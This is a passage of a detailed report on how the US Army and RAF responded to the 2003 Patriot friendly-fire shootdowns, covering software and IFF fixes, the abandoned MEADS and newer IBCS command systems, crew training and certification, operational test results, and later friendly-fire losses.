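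Patriot's upgrades were slow to include Mode 5. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists better combat identification and the Mode 5 function of Patriot's interrogator among the purposes of PDB-8. It reported on that release's main operational test in April 2018, fifteen years after the shootdowns. Mode 5 also works only if the aircraft can answer in it, so upgrading Patriot alone is not enough.

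A new mode wouldn't have saved the Tornado if, as the RAF board thought most likely, its transponder had lost power.

The British changes dealt with that problem more directly. Besides the IFF check after take-off, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted the Tornado modified so that a cockpit warning would come on if the IFF failed for any reason, according to the Ministry of Defence. The warning would alert the crew if the transponder failed after the check, and they could then use the existing procedure for returning without IFF.

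The board asked for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. In May 2004 the ministry wrote that it was implementing all the recommendations, but this doesn't show that it finished.

### Routes and schedules

The Defense Science Board's proposal for safe return corridors is harder to follow, because coalition aircraft already had set routes in 2003. The problem, at least for the Tornado, was that planners hadn't allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

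Current doctrine covers that point in *JP 3-01*, which says planners should consider where air defence weapons are positioned and integrate the plan for controlling airspace with the plan for defending it. Orders based on those plans can set up air routes and restricted areas. This is the right advice, but it doesn't show that routes have become safer, since Patriot shot down the Tornado despite published procedures. To judge whether they have, outsiders would need to compare the routes used in a later war with the positions of the batteries.

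Philip Coyle, the former head of Pentagon testing, told SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot operators which aircraft were likely to fly over them. A list of returning flights would have needed no new radar or data link, and even a battery connected by radio relay could have received it. A crew that expected a group of jets to land beyond it at about 03:00 would have had a reason to doubt a missile symbol at 02:48. Such a list is less reliable when flights run late or change plans, and it would help little when a crew had only seconds to decide.

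### The successor that never arrived

The Defense Science Board expected the shared air picture to come largely from the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which the United States was developing with Germany and Italy. MEADS would have close links to other air defence systems, and each battery would have three radars that could scan in every direction. The board concluded that this design could incorporate the lessons of Iraq.

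The Pentagon merged the Patriot and MEADS programmes and planned to move from Patriot to MEADS in stages. The test office's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* describes the plan as of 2004. New command equipment would replace Patriot's and undergo its main operational test in fiscal year 2009. A lighter launcher and an improved missile would follow in 2011, and the complete system, including the new radars, in 2016.

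The sequence made sense given the shootdowns, because the equipment that helped crews understand the battle came first. The board called the migration "a challenging task" and recommended that the Army take a conservative course and keep Patriot in good condition until it had proved each part of MEADS and integrated it into the battalions.

Much of that caution proved justified. The Pentagon had decided by late 2011 not to field MEADS, according to DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS)*. A year later, DOT&E reported that design and development would end in fiscal year 2013. The Army thus lost the system that the board had counted on to end a battery's isolation. Patriot stayed in service, and in 2026 the Army had 15 active Patriot battalions and planned to add three more.

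The Army improved Patriot's links. In a joint demonstration during the PDB-6 test, Patriot worked markedly better with other air defence systems than it had in 2002, though some problems remained, according to *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*.

### The Integrated Battle Command System

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) now has the job of connecting Army air defences. The Army intends it to replace the separate control stations of Patriot and its other air defence weapons. It joins radars and launchers in one network, so a crew no longer depends only on its own radar. If interference created a false track at one radar, and another radar with a clear view of the same sky detected nothing, the crew would have reason to doubt the track.

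IBCS is well past the planning stage. The Congressional Research Service puts the price of a four-battery Patriot battalion with IBCS and a new radar at $1.792 billion, so the three extra battalions would cost about $5.4 billion. In August 2025, Denmark asked to buy a version of Patriot with IBCS, but it reportedly cancelled the request a month later and chose a European system.

But the older control van was still in use in 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the only crewed part of a Patriot unit, typically with three people. Crews can now work from a version set up on the ground with protective cover around it, according to Aviation Week. Neither source gives the number of battalions that have switched from the van to IBCS.

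Army leaders also still consider isolation a problem. According to Aviation Week, the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command wants to stop deploying unprotected Patriot batteries that operate in isolation. Twenty-one years earlier, the Defense Science Board had described a battery as "very much alone." The leaders in 2026 were worried mainly about Iranian attacks on the batteries and about linking them to offensive weapons, so their complaint wasn't identical to the board's. But the shared picture that the board wanted was clearly not yet routine.

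### The record so far

The table includes the Air Force's wartime decision and one British finding that was not a published recommendation, because both concern the same problems.

| Measure | Who proposed or ordered it | What happened | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require Air Force approval for every shot | US Air Force, 2003 | In force for the rest of the invasion; similar limits in 2017 | Hawley | Adopted; present rules cannot be determined |
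| Give operators more control of engagements | Defense Science Board and Army Research Laboratory, 2004 | Weapon Safe by 2011; automatic mode out of use by 2026 | Armed Forces Journal; Congressional Research Service | Adopted |
| Re-examine who decides to fire | Army Research Laboratory, 2004 | Army tested a Fire Coordination Center in 2006 and added oversight | Hawley | Partly adopted; the centre's fate cannot be determined |
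| Change software and displays | Defense Science Board, 2004 | PDB-6 and later releases | Hawley; DefenceTalk | Partly adopted; details not public |
| Tighten anti-radiation missile criteria | Finding of the RAF board, 2004 | No public confirmation | Ministry of Defence | Cannot be determined |
| Fix Mode 4 | Defense Science Board, 2004 | PDB-8 included Mode 5 work by 2018 | DOT&E | Partly adopted, through a replacement |
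| Create safe return corridors | Defense Science Board, 2004 | Doctrine provides for protected routes | *JP 3-01* | Cannot be determined |
| Build a shared air picture | Defense Science Board, 2004 | Better links by 2007; IBCS under way in 2026 | Congressional Research Service; Aviation Week | Partly adopted |
| Maintain Patriot while moving gradually to MEADS | Defense Science Board, 2004 | Army kept Patriot; Pentagon decided by late 2011 not to field MEADS | DOT&E | Patriot kept; MEADS dropped |
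| Check IFF after take-off and warn Tornado crews of every failure | Head of RAF Strike Command, 2004 | Work under way in May 2004 | Ministry of Defence | Completion cannot be determined |
| Coordinate airspace planning and operations more closely | RAF board, 2004 | Work under way in May 2004 | Ministry of Defence | Completion cannot be determined |

### The cost against ballistic missiles

Pressing a consent button delays a shot far less than asking the Air Force for permission does. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in the decision without delaying a shot much, and a rough calculation supports this.

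A crew had about 90 seconds to detect and engage an Iraqi FROG-7 rocket. Bertuccelli's timeline allows 20 seconds for detection and another 20 for selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile, which leaves 50 seconds. If the crew spends 30 of them checking the track, it has 20 left to give consent, which takes two or three seconds.

If the crew must ask its battalion, the battalion must ask an Air Force controller, and the answer must come back the same way, approval takes four messages. At eight seconds each, they take 32 seconds, which is longer than the crew has. A direct link to the controller would need only two messages, and their 16 seconds would just fit within the time available. Better communications can therefore make outside approval possible in some cases where it would otherwise take too long.

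Hawley gives less than ten seconds for some engagements, which would be too little time to use even the direct link. Even when the crew still fires in time, a delay means that the interceptor meets the missile closer to the people it threatens, which would matter most if the missile carried a chemical warhead.

Even a few missed intercepts could kill more people than a strict firing rule saves. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington, told SpaceNews that Patriot had likely saved hundreds of lives in Iraq. He gave no calculation, but if the number was 200, each of the nine intercepts saved about 22 people on average. A rule that prevented both shootdowns would have saved three people. On those figures, the rule would have led to more deaths than it prevented if it blocked more than about 1.5% of intercepts.

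That threshold depends heavily on Spring's guess. If the nine intercepts saved only 20 people, the rule could have prevented up to 15% of those intercepts without a net loss of life.

A commander can avoid most of the delay by approving some targets in advance, such as any ballistic missile heading for a defended area. But the crew would again be relying on the computer to identify ballistic missiles, and the track that led to White's death would have counted as an approved target.

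## What did the Army change in training and in crew careers?

A control that requires an operator's consent helps only if the operator can tell a doubtful track from a real missile. The Army Research Laboratory's team spent five years helping the Army act on the team's findings. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that changes to Patriot's controls repeatedly created new training needs because crews had to use the system differently.

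The laboratory and the Defense Science Board both asked for better training in late 2004. The laboratory wanted the Army to re-examine the level of expertise that Patriot requires, and deliberately wrote "expertise" rather than "training". A month later the board recommended that crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", as Hawley quotes it. The board's recommendation was easier to follow, because an instructor can add surprises to an existing course. The Army did much less to raise the level of expertise, which could require longer courses, better instructors and different careers.

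### Deliberate practice

The laboratory preferred deliberate practice, in which people work repeatedly on cases that stretch their ability and get immediate feedback from an expert. Hawley and Mares describe how a unit could organise it. Trainers would break the job down until they reached skills the soldiers already had, then write scenarios that required the skills they lacked. Soldiers would practise each skill until they were competent, and gradually combine the skills into a whole air battle.

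Crews first train on ordinary battles in which nothing is misleading. Once they handle these reliably, instructors introduce ambiguous tracks and equipment that can't be trusted, so that crews learn to notice for themselves when a situation is no longer routine.

Suppose a crew in a simulator fires at a friendly jet that the computer has labelled a missile. In a poor review, the instructor tells the crew that it shot down a friend and runs the scenario again. In deliberate practice, the instructor also asks what the operator expected the track to do next, and explains which part of its speed or height data should have made the operator doubt the label. The crew then tries a different case in which a similar clue matters. The method depends heavily on the instructor, who needs recent console experience and teaching ability.

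### The demonstration with 5-52 Air Defense Artillery

The laboratory and the Army's air defence school tried the method with soldiers from 5-52 Air Defense Artillery, an operational battalion. According to Riggs's sources, one of its batteries had shot down Nathan White. The laboratory's report on the demonstration appeared four years later, so many of the soldiers from 2003 had probably moved on.

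Patriot units could already practise on simulations built into their own equipment, and a separate facility offered advanced exercises that connected all the stations involved in an engagement. But the team thought the built-in simulations prepared units poorly for those exercises, so it combined a stand-alone simulator with prototype lessons and military experts as instructors.

The team wanted to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it. In his article, Hawley says the results were "positive" on all three points, but doesn't give the number of participants, the measures or any scores. The laboratory also issued Hawley's 40-page report, *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (2007), which the Army approved for public release.

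A "positive" result alone doesn't show that the soldiers became better at catching the computer's mistakes than they would have with ordinary training. The team would have needed a second group that spent the same number of hours on the same simulator without the new lessons and expert feedback. Both groups could then have been tested on misclassified aircraft in scenarios they hadn't seen. Without that comparison, any improvement might have come from the extra practice or the better equipment. Hawley called the demonstration "a tentative first step".

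### What the Army adopted

The Army adopted the stand-alone trainers more readily than the method. After the demonstration, air defence leaders became more favourable to the trainers, and units could then acquire them. When Graves and colleagues studied Patriot training between 2014 and 2016, the Army had a computer-based simulator called the Reconfigurable Table Top Trainer. The air defence school employed two civilians who wrote customised training packages for units.

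In 2007 Hawley expected schools and units to revise their training around deliberate practice. Four years later he reported little follow-up, although he considered the training changes the most important part of the reform. Citing more than 50 years of military training research, he argued that lesson design often matters more than simulator realism.

The Army changed some of what it taught. By 2017, according to Hawley, crews trained on incidents similar to those of 2003. Instructors also taught them how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track and encouraged them to do so, a clear departure from the old doctrine of trusting the system.

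But most of these changes added to or modified older courses. The Army hadn't introduced the new approaches that Hawley's team recommended or substantially lengthened training in its schools and units.

### Surprises in crew certification

Graves and colleagues give more detail than Hawley's short summary. They interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the air defence school and another 30 in operational units and their headquarters. They also watched two battalions go through certification before overseas missions.

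An outside team from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command ran the certification, with experts from other Patriot battalions and retired specialists who operated the simulations. Crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and reviewed their performance afterwards. Role players acted as higher headquarters. The simulation operators added unfamiliar but plausible situations, sometimes at short notice, and some scenarios included degraded equipment or communications. Units therefore faced at least some of the surprises that the Defense Science Board wanted.

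Even so, a crew faced only one or two decisions a day that went beyond prioritising its tasks, which would come to 10 to 20 over ten days of certification. When a crew did badly, the evaluators often reran the same scenario or a close variation, and the crew tended to repeat its earlier steps instead of working out a new solution.

The researchers also found that deliberate practice was difficult to apply because Patriot experts rarely agreed on every aspect of the critical thinking that a scenario required, and they had no standard set of best practices for making decisions. An instructor can easily correct a switch in the wrong position, but has more difficulty giving authoritative feedback on a judgement that other experts would dispute.

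Stricter rules of engagement can also give crews less practice at making decisions. On some missions, commanders specified the permissions and steps for an engagement so exactly that crews had little left to decide. Such rules may protect friendly aircraft while communications work, but a crew that always follows instructions from headquarters will be less prepared to act on its own if it loses contact.

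### A trainer for decisions

To give crews more practice, Graves and colleagues built the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a set of lessons for desktop computers. They asked 26 experts which situations required difficult decisions and identified nine types. These included resolving a wrong classification and facing a possible anti-radiation missile attack in which the system might mislabel a track. The lessons are set in an imaginary war in the southeastern United States and use public sources to describe enemy weapons, so they don't reveal secrets about Patriot.

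The team tested the trainer with enlisted operators and warrant officers from the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade at Fort Bragg. Participants reported improvement in all 11 areas the team asked about. The improvement was statistically significant in six areas and could have been due to chance in the other five.

These results are encouraging but limited, because the soldiers rated their own understanding and skill. People who enjoy a course may feel more capable without making better decisions. A stronger test would measure how often the soldiers accepted a false missile label before the lessons, after them, and several months later.

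The researchers gave copies of the trainer to the air defence school, the certification team and two operational headquarters. They presented it as a supplement to existing instruction, so its distribution doesn't mean the Army made it a standard part of crew training.

### Who received the most instruction?

The table shows the main Patriot courses that Graves and colleagues describe.

| Course | Students | Length | Patriot content |
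|---|---|---|---|
| Enlisted operator course | New soldiers | 20 weeks | Operation and maintenance, basic tactics and an introduction to the control stations |
| Officer basic course | New lieutenants | 18 weeks and 3 days | Part of a 12-week phase on air defence |
| Warrant officer basic course | Experienced sergeants | 35 weeks | Maintenance, logistics and six to seven weeks of tactics |
| Patriot Master Gunner | Senior sergeants | 10 weeks | Technical expertise and how to run crew training |
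| Patriot Top Gun | Selected officers and warrant officers | 6 weeks | The system's capabilities and planning a defence |

The enlisted course was only a week longer than the one the laboratory described in 2006, which supports Hawley's statement that training times had changed little. New lieutenants took the shortest of the three basic courses, and only a fraction of it covered Patriot, although a lieutenant often had the authority to approve a shot. The school had little reason to spend more time on Patriot because most new lieutenants went to units without it.

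The battery therefore had to teach much of the job. It usually relied on a battery trainer, a soldier or officer who did the work as an extra duty because no official post existed. Some had passed the Master Gunner course, from which 72% of students graduated, but many had little or no preparation. One was a specialist, a junior enlisted rank, whom the unit chose partly for his "knack for teaching". The 5-52 demonstration had used expert instructors, though the specialist may still have been a good choice.

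The Army also kept the same structure for certifying crews. A battery needed at least two certified crews, and the main two were supposed to pass both Table VIII and the more demanding Table XII. Requiring Table XII makes a battery less likely to rely on crews with only the entry-level certificate. But most of the certification training the researchers saw still tested whether crews could carry out procedures.

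At least some officers later studied the errors behind the Tornado's loss more directly. The Fires Center of Excellence's *Patriot TOP GUN Individual Student Assessment Plan (ISAP)* (2022) lists Patriot's software limitations, its logic for classifying anti-radiation missiles and its IFF operations among the topics of one exam, which students need a score of 90% to pass.

That exam consists of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so it tests knowledge rather than the ability to use it in an air battle. It counts for 200 of the course's 1,000 points, while a presentation on planning a defence counts for 400. The course mainly prepares people to plan defences and advise commanders. Graduates could teach crews what they learn, but the assessment plan doesn't show whether they do or whether new operators study the same material.

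### Time at the console

In 2017 Hawley wrote that operators' tours were still too short. He gave no figures for their length, so it is hard to judge how large the problem was or whether it had improved.

Longer training requires longer tours. If a lieutenant spends 24 months with a crew and takes eight months to qualify, the battery gets 16 months of qualified work. Doubling the training to 16 months without extending the tour would cut that to eight, and the Army would need twice as many lieutenants to keep the same number of qualified officers on duty. Extending the tour to 32 months would restore the 16 months of qualified work but delay the lieutenant's next job.

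The Army already had people with much of the experience Hawley wanted. Patriot warrant officers are former sergeants who have usually worked with the system for years before their 35-week course. Several told Graves and colleagues that they had served as tactical control officers, but the researchers saw only lieutenants in that position. The assistant's post normally belongs to a sergeant, but the researchers also saw it filled by junior soldiers, including a private who did so routinely.

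Patriot had specialist warrant officers, but units often seem to have used them away from the console. This qualifies the laboratory's complaint that Patriot lacked a specialist career like that of Army helicopter pilots. Warrant officers also oversee maintenance and training standards, so moving one to the console might leave a gap in that work.

To limit the harm from turnover, Hawley and Mares suggested adapting crew resource management, the coordination training that airlines use. Hawley's later accounts don't list it among the changes the Army made.

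The three battalions that the Army plans to add would need 24 to 36 more crews, with four batteries per battalion and two or three crews per battery. Unless the Army keeps experienced operators longer, that demand could add to the pressure to certify new ones quickly.

Changing tours for one branch might also require exceptions to Army-wide rules. Hawley compares Patriot units with air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious failures. He notes that several such organisations had to develop their own subcultures, often at odds with the larger organisations they belonged to.

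### Who could order a training fix?

The Army's rules made it easier to ignore a finding about training than one about equipment. Soldiers preparing for the 2006 test of the PDB-6 software completed their scheduled training events but missed their performance objectives, both individually and as crews. Hawley's team found that many of the faults it had described earlier remained, including low standards and poor feedback.

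Equipment faults required a "get well" plan, but the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand one for training. Responsibility for training was also split between the Training and Doctrine Command, which ran the schools, and Forces Command and other major commands, which oversaw training in units. A short course could therefore leave a crew with poor judgement, and weak practice in its battalion could fail to correct it, but no single command had to fix both problems. Hawley believed that only the Army's operations staff could order the commands to act.

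He wanted the Army to take training, doctrine and procedures as seriously as equipment after a test. For example, it could refuse to release new software until ordinary crews had shown that they could use it safely. But the programme manager doesn't run the schools or decide how long soldiers stay in a crew, so the rule would work only if someone with authority over the programme, the schools and crew assignments could require a joint plan. The rule could also delay software that crews needed against missiles.

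This division of authority helps explain which reforms succeeded. A unit can acquire a simulator and a school can add a scenario without changing anyone's career, but longer courses and tours require several organisations to give up money, instructors or people. Cost probably mattered too, because the Army had no firm evidence of how many mistaken shots the longer courses and tours would prevent.

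## Did later tests and operations show that the problem was solved?

In 2006, in the Army's first large test of its new software, PDB-6, crews shot down friendly aircraft in simulation under conditions like those in Iraq. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found the training of Patriot operators inadequate for that release and the next three, the last of which soldiers tested in 2017. In real operations, the public record contains no confirmed case of a US Patriot battery shooting down a friendly aircraft since April 2003, but this is weaker evidence that the problem was solved than it may seem.

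### The PDB-6 test

The Army used the PDB-6 Limited User Test to see how the new software worked with soldiers at the controls. DOT&E's *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, a chapter of its fiscal year 2006 annual report, lists the parts of the test. In August and September 2006, a simulator at Fort Bliss fed artificial targets into real Patriot equipment. Testers in Colorado checked Patriot's links to other systems, and in November the unit ran its equipment for a sustained period on a Texas range. Patriot also intercepted two ballistic missiles and a cruise missile in flight tests.

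The flight tests went well, but hitting a target missile on a range doesn't show whether a crew can avoid shooting down a friendly jet. The simulated battles were more relevant. Hawley, whose team evaluated human performance in the test, writes that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent". Patriot dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections.

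He had expected trouble because his team had watched the unit miss its performance objectives in training. The training did not focus enough on the air battle, which was the unit's main job in the test.

Hawley doesn't give the number of fratricides or of friendly aircraft in the simulations, so the results can't be compared with 2003. DOT&E's chapter for fiscal year 2007 doesn't mention fratricide. It reports "mixed performance against cruise missiles and aircraft", but this appears to refer to enemy missiles and aircraft. The claim that fratricides recurred therefore depends on Hawley's account. He saw the test first-hand, but he was also looking for problems he had warned about.

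The test also left out much of what went wrong in Iraq. The Army had only one simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. According to Central Command, two batteries and the battalion's control station reinforced one another's mistake on 2 April 2003, which a test of a single battery couldn't reproduce. Patriot's initial operational test, completed before the war, had the same limit. DOT&E wrote in 2004 that data from the war suggested a need for one or two more simulators.

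DOT&E also wanted the Army to upgrade the simulators to model IFF, but it doesn't explain how the existing simulator treated friendly aircraft. If those aircraft couldn't answer an interrogation, crews lacked an aid they would normally have, and the test may have exaggerated the danger. If the simulator simply labelled the aircraft friendly, it left out the transponder faults that mattered in 2003.

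### Rewritten events and pressure to release

When the crews struggled, test planners restricted or rewrote events to work around their weaknesses. Hawley saw "a great deal" of this. He doesn't describe the changes, but a planner might thin out a crowded scenario until the crew could cope. Such changes would tend to hide fratricides, which makes the ones that still occurred more worrying.

Hawley says that poor preparation of the soldiers almost inevitably leads to a "hollow test", which meets the testing requirement but gives officials little information about the system. He takes the term from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Hawley also found that testers concentrated on hardware and software and thought questionnaires could deal with most questions about the operators. He attributes this bias partly to the Army's habit of treating soldiers'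 performance as a support matter, separate from the system's performance.

After the test, his team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of PDB-6 on the promise of later fixes. He doesn't say who applied it. Such promises had a poor record, because the Army hadn't yet acted on similar problems from earlier tests and from Iraq.

Despite its flaws, PDB-6 might have been safer than the version it replaced, which was a reasonable argument for releasing it. To judge whether it was safer, officials needed to compare the two versions with similar crews in the same scenarios. Neither Hawley nor DOT&E describes such a comparison.

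### Was it the crew or the software?

A tester who knows only how many friendly aircraft were shot down can't tell whether the software needs more fixing or the crew needs more training, a problem called confounding. Suppose a crew in a simulation shoots down six of 100 friendly aircraft. The software may have labelled ten of them as missiles, and the crew caught four of the errors. Or the software may have mislabelled only six, and the crew caught none. The software did worse in the first case, and the crew did worse in the second.

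Testers can partly separate the two by recording every wrong label and every time an operator steps in. They can also run the same scenarios with a well-trained crew. If that crew shoots down far fewer friendly aircraft, training explains much of the problem. If it does no better, the software or the time available is probably the cause. The separation is imperfect because operators load settings that affect how the computer behaves, so a poor crew can also cause some of the wrong labels.

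Hawley wants testers to confirm, before a test starts, that soldiers have the skill it requires. DOT&E later asked for test units with the same mix of skill levels as ordinary units. The Army needs to test with both kinds of crew, because skilled crews show what the system can do and ordinary crews show what is likely to happen when the Army fields it.

The unit's poor preparation therefore weakened the PDB-6 test more as evidence about the software than as a warning about using it. Other units with the same quality of training could expect similar trouble. Hawley notes that units can make up for poor initial training as they use new equipment, so the danger might have fallen with time, but the crews would have been learning while on duty near friendly aircraft.

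### Later software releases

The table shows what DOT&E reported about crews and about classification and identification in its public chapters on Patriot.

| Release | Test dates | Crews | Classification and identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006–07 | Some operations required expertise above the Army's training standard | Simulator tested one battery at a time |
| PDB-6.5, during development | 2008–09 | Army rewrote 46 of 102 critical tasks | Patriot misclassified some targets and engaged some it shouldn't have |
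| PDB-6.5 | 2009–10 | System too complex for operators' existing capabilities and training | First operational test to simulate two batteries together |
| PDB-7 | 2012–13 | Training inadequate for complex engagements | No robust test of links with other systems |
| PDB-8 | Ended in 2017 | Training still inadequate, with new problems in fitting the system to its users | Release meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks |

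The errors during the development of PDB-6.5 are the clearest official evidence that Patriot could still misclassify targets after PDB-6. DOT&E's chapter for fiscal year 2009 reports them but doesn't specify whether any of the targets represented friendly aircraft. Developers run tests partly to find faults before a release, and the system met most of its objectives. The Army couldn't test the new Mode 5 IFF because the Federal Aviation Administration feared that its signals would endanger air traffic. Engineers later disabled the function that caused the concern.

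Hawley's 2011 article in *Armed Forces Journal* quotes DOT&E's director, J. Michael Gilmore, on the latest Patriot test, presumably that of PDB-6.5. Gilmore said the system required "a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard". DOT&E had said almost the same thing in 2007, but only about some operations. Hawley writes that the Army's own evaluators had reached the same conclusion about PDB-6, but they and DOT&E may have used the same test data.

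DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*, on the PDB-6.5 test, reports that Patriot performed better against some threats and worse against others. DOT&E couldn't determine overall performance against enemy aircraft because the programme office hadn't run the simulations needed to show whether Patriot's interceptors would destroy them. None of DOT&E's public accounts of these tests gives the rate at which Patriot mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft.

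The PDB-7 test was confounded too. According to DOT&E's *Patriot*, the Army transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy, leaving many beginners. For PDB-6.5, the Army had repeated part of the test without representative soldiers at the controls. DOT&E noted in 2011 that this software was already in the field and that the procedures crews used against some threats had made the system perform worse.

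DOT&E repeated its criticism of Patriot training almost every year, sometimes without new evidence. The chapters for 2014 and 2016 came out between the PDB-7 and PDB-8 tests and mostly restated earlier findings. Stronger evidence comes from four operational tests over eleven years, which used different software and revealed the same weakness.

In the last of these, for PDB-8, Patriot engaged all five of its flight-test targets, but DOT&E judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. DOT&E's *PAC-3* (2018) found PDB-8 at least as effective as PDB-7, and the results supported fielding it. The public chapter doesn't show how well PDB-8 reduced false tracks, which was one of its purposes. A cybersecurity test covered in DOT&E's 2019 chapter found some shortfalls.

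### Tests with missiles and crowded skies

Patriot shot down the Tornado after misclassifying it as an anti-radiation missile, and DOT&E's chapters provide some evidence of later work on classification. The Army planned a flight test in December 2007 to verify improvements to Patriot's classification software, according to DOT&E's chapter for fiscal year 2008. The targets were two simulated anti-radiation missiles, so engineers had probably changed how Patriot recognised that threat. It isn't clear whether they had tightened the criteria that the British board criticised.

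Both targets failed shortly after launch, so the test could not show whether the problem was solved. The Army had earlier struggled to find a suitable target, and in 2015 DOT&E was still asking for a flight test with a suitable one. In a separate tracking-only test, an operator manually classified the target as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew made procedural errors.

A successful flight test would have shown only that Patriot could still recognise and hit a real anti-radiation missile. To learn whether it would avoid engaging a Tornado, testers would also need to have friendly jets descend steeply towards a battery while the crew tracked them without live missiles. Engineers need both results to judge how far they can safely tighten the criteria.

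DOT&E also wanted Patriot tested in exercises with other services and allies, among large numbers of different aircraft. It formally recommended this in its chapter for fiscal year 2005 and was still repeating the recommendation ten years later. The Army made more progress on simulation. It acquired a second simulator, and by 2013 the request to model IFF no longer appeared among DOT&E's unresolved recommendations. But testing in exercises still lacked the crowded skies that had made identification so difficult in 2003.

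### What Patriot crews said went wrong

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues asked soldiers which problems most endangered a mission. They interviewed 29 operators, trainers, evaluators and other Patriot soldiers, and observed nine training sessions or reviews. The interviews probably took place between late 2016 and 2019, since Army air defence staff reviewed the list of problems in October 2016. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, and the eight trainers averaged 13.

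Each soldier ranked eight problems by how badly they could harm a mission. A score of eight meant the most harmful.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what mode the system is in | 4.3 |
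| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 3.0 |
| Managing system settings and fire control at once | 2.8 |

Uncritical acceptance, or automation bias, was central to the Army Research Laboratory's explanation of the shootdowns, but these soldiers ranked it second from last. Most said Army training had stressed its dangers so strongly that they wouldn't simply let the computer decide to fire. This suggests the training had changed since 2003, when the Army taught crews to trust the system.

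It is weaker evidence that the crews' behaviour had changed, because people who trust a machine too much may not realise that they do. Warrant officers expressed more concern about automation bias than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better may see the danger more clearly, but the groups they studied were too small to compare statistically.

The low ranking may also partly reflect how the problems were labeled. According to the interviews, operators who don't understand the system can miss a fault and assume the computer is right, so the problem that soldiers ranked highest can lead to the one they ranked second from last.

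Most soldiers weren't worried about identifying tracks, as long as they followed procedures and others could check their work. They expected more difficulty if they lost their main communications or had several urgent tasks at once. The battery that shot down the Tornado had poor communications, so the soldiers' confidence applies least to a situation like that one.

Some soldiers also dismissed the danger of losing track of which mode the system was in, because their training covered it. Others thought this mistake could lead to fratricide, as it did on 2 April 2003 if Hawley's account is right.

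The researchers proposed seven changes to training, including teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and measuring their supervisory skills directly. Evaluators often looked only at outcomes, such as whether a crew had avoided a fratricide, but a crew with weak skills can get the right outcome by luck. The study collected opinions and didn't measure how often crews caught a wrong label.

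### The new command system

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), the planned replacement for Patriot's control stations, failed its first limited user test in 2016 after a few days of trouble getting it to run. It did better in 2020, according to Army Times' *Latest variant of Patriot missile misfired in major test of command system*. On 20 August that year, several radars tracked a cruise missile and a ballistic missile, and IBCS combined their reports into a single track for each. Patriot's newest interceptor misfired, but IBCS assigned another, which destroyed the ballistic missile. A week earlier, IBCS had helped soldiers defeat two cruise missiles while jamming knocked out part of the network.

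These results matter for friendly fire because in 2003 the armed forces were poor at matching tracks from different radars. But soldiers on a test range who expect two hostile missiles don't face the same identification problem as a crew with friendly jets returning overhead. The Army Times article doesn't mention friendly aircraft in either test.

### Friendly aircraft lost since 2003

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blames "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon.

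People familiar with the shootdown of three US F-15Es believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*, a Bosnian news report, attributes the same view to the Wall Street Journal's sources and notes that early suspicion fell on Kuwait's Patriots. It also quotes a defence editor who thought the damage and the crews' survival pointed to missiles with smaller warheads than Patriot's.

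Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service list all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that the losses were friendly fire, but it isn't evidence that Patriot was responsible.

Another possible case involves Ukraine. DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* (2026) links to an August 2024 story headlined as a Ukrainian investigation into whether a Patriot had shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s. An investigation doesn't establish that a Patriot was responsible, so this loss shouldn't be counted against the system without better evidence. Even if a Patriot did shoot down the jet, the Ukrainian crew would have had different rules and training from a US crew.

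The same kind of error has happened with another weapon. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship had mistaken the jet for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. As with the Vincennes, a cruiser's larger command staff didn't prevent the mistake.

### Does a clean record show that Patriot is safer?

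A Patriot shootdown of a crewed American jet would be hard to keep secret for long, so the lack of a known case is fair evidence that few, if any, have happened. It is much weaker evidence that Patriot no longer misidentifies aircraft as missiles.

Stricter firing rules can prevent friendly-fire shootdowns even if the software has not improved. Suppose a battery labels ten friendly jets as missiles but must ask headquarters before firing, and headquarters refuses each time. It shoots down no friendly aircraft, just like a battery that labels every jet correctly. But if it loses contact with headquarters and its rules then allow it to fire in self-defence, it could shoot down the next friendly jet it mislabels.

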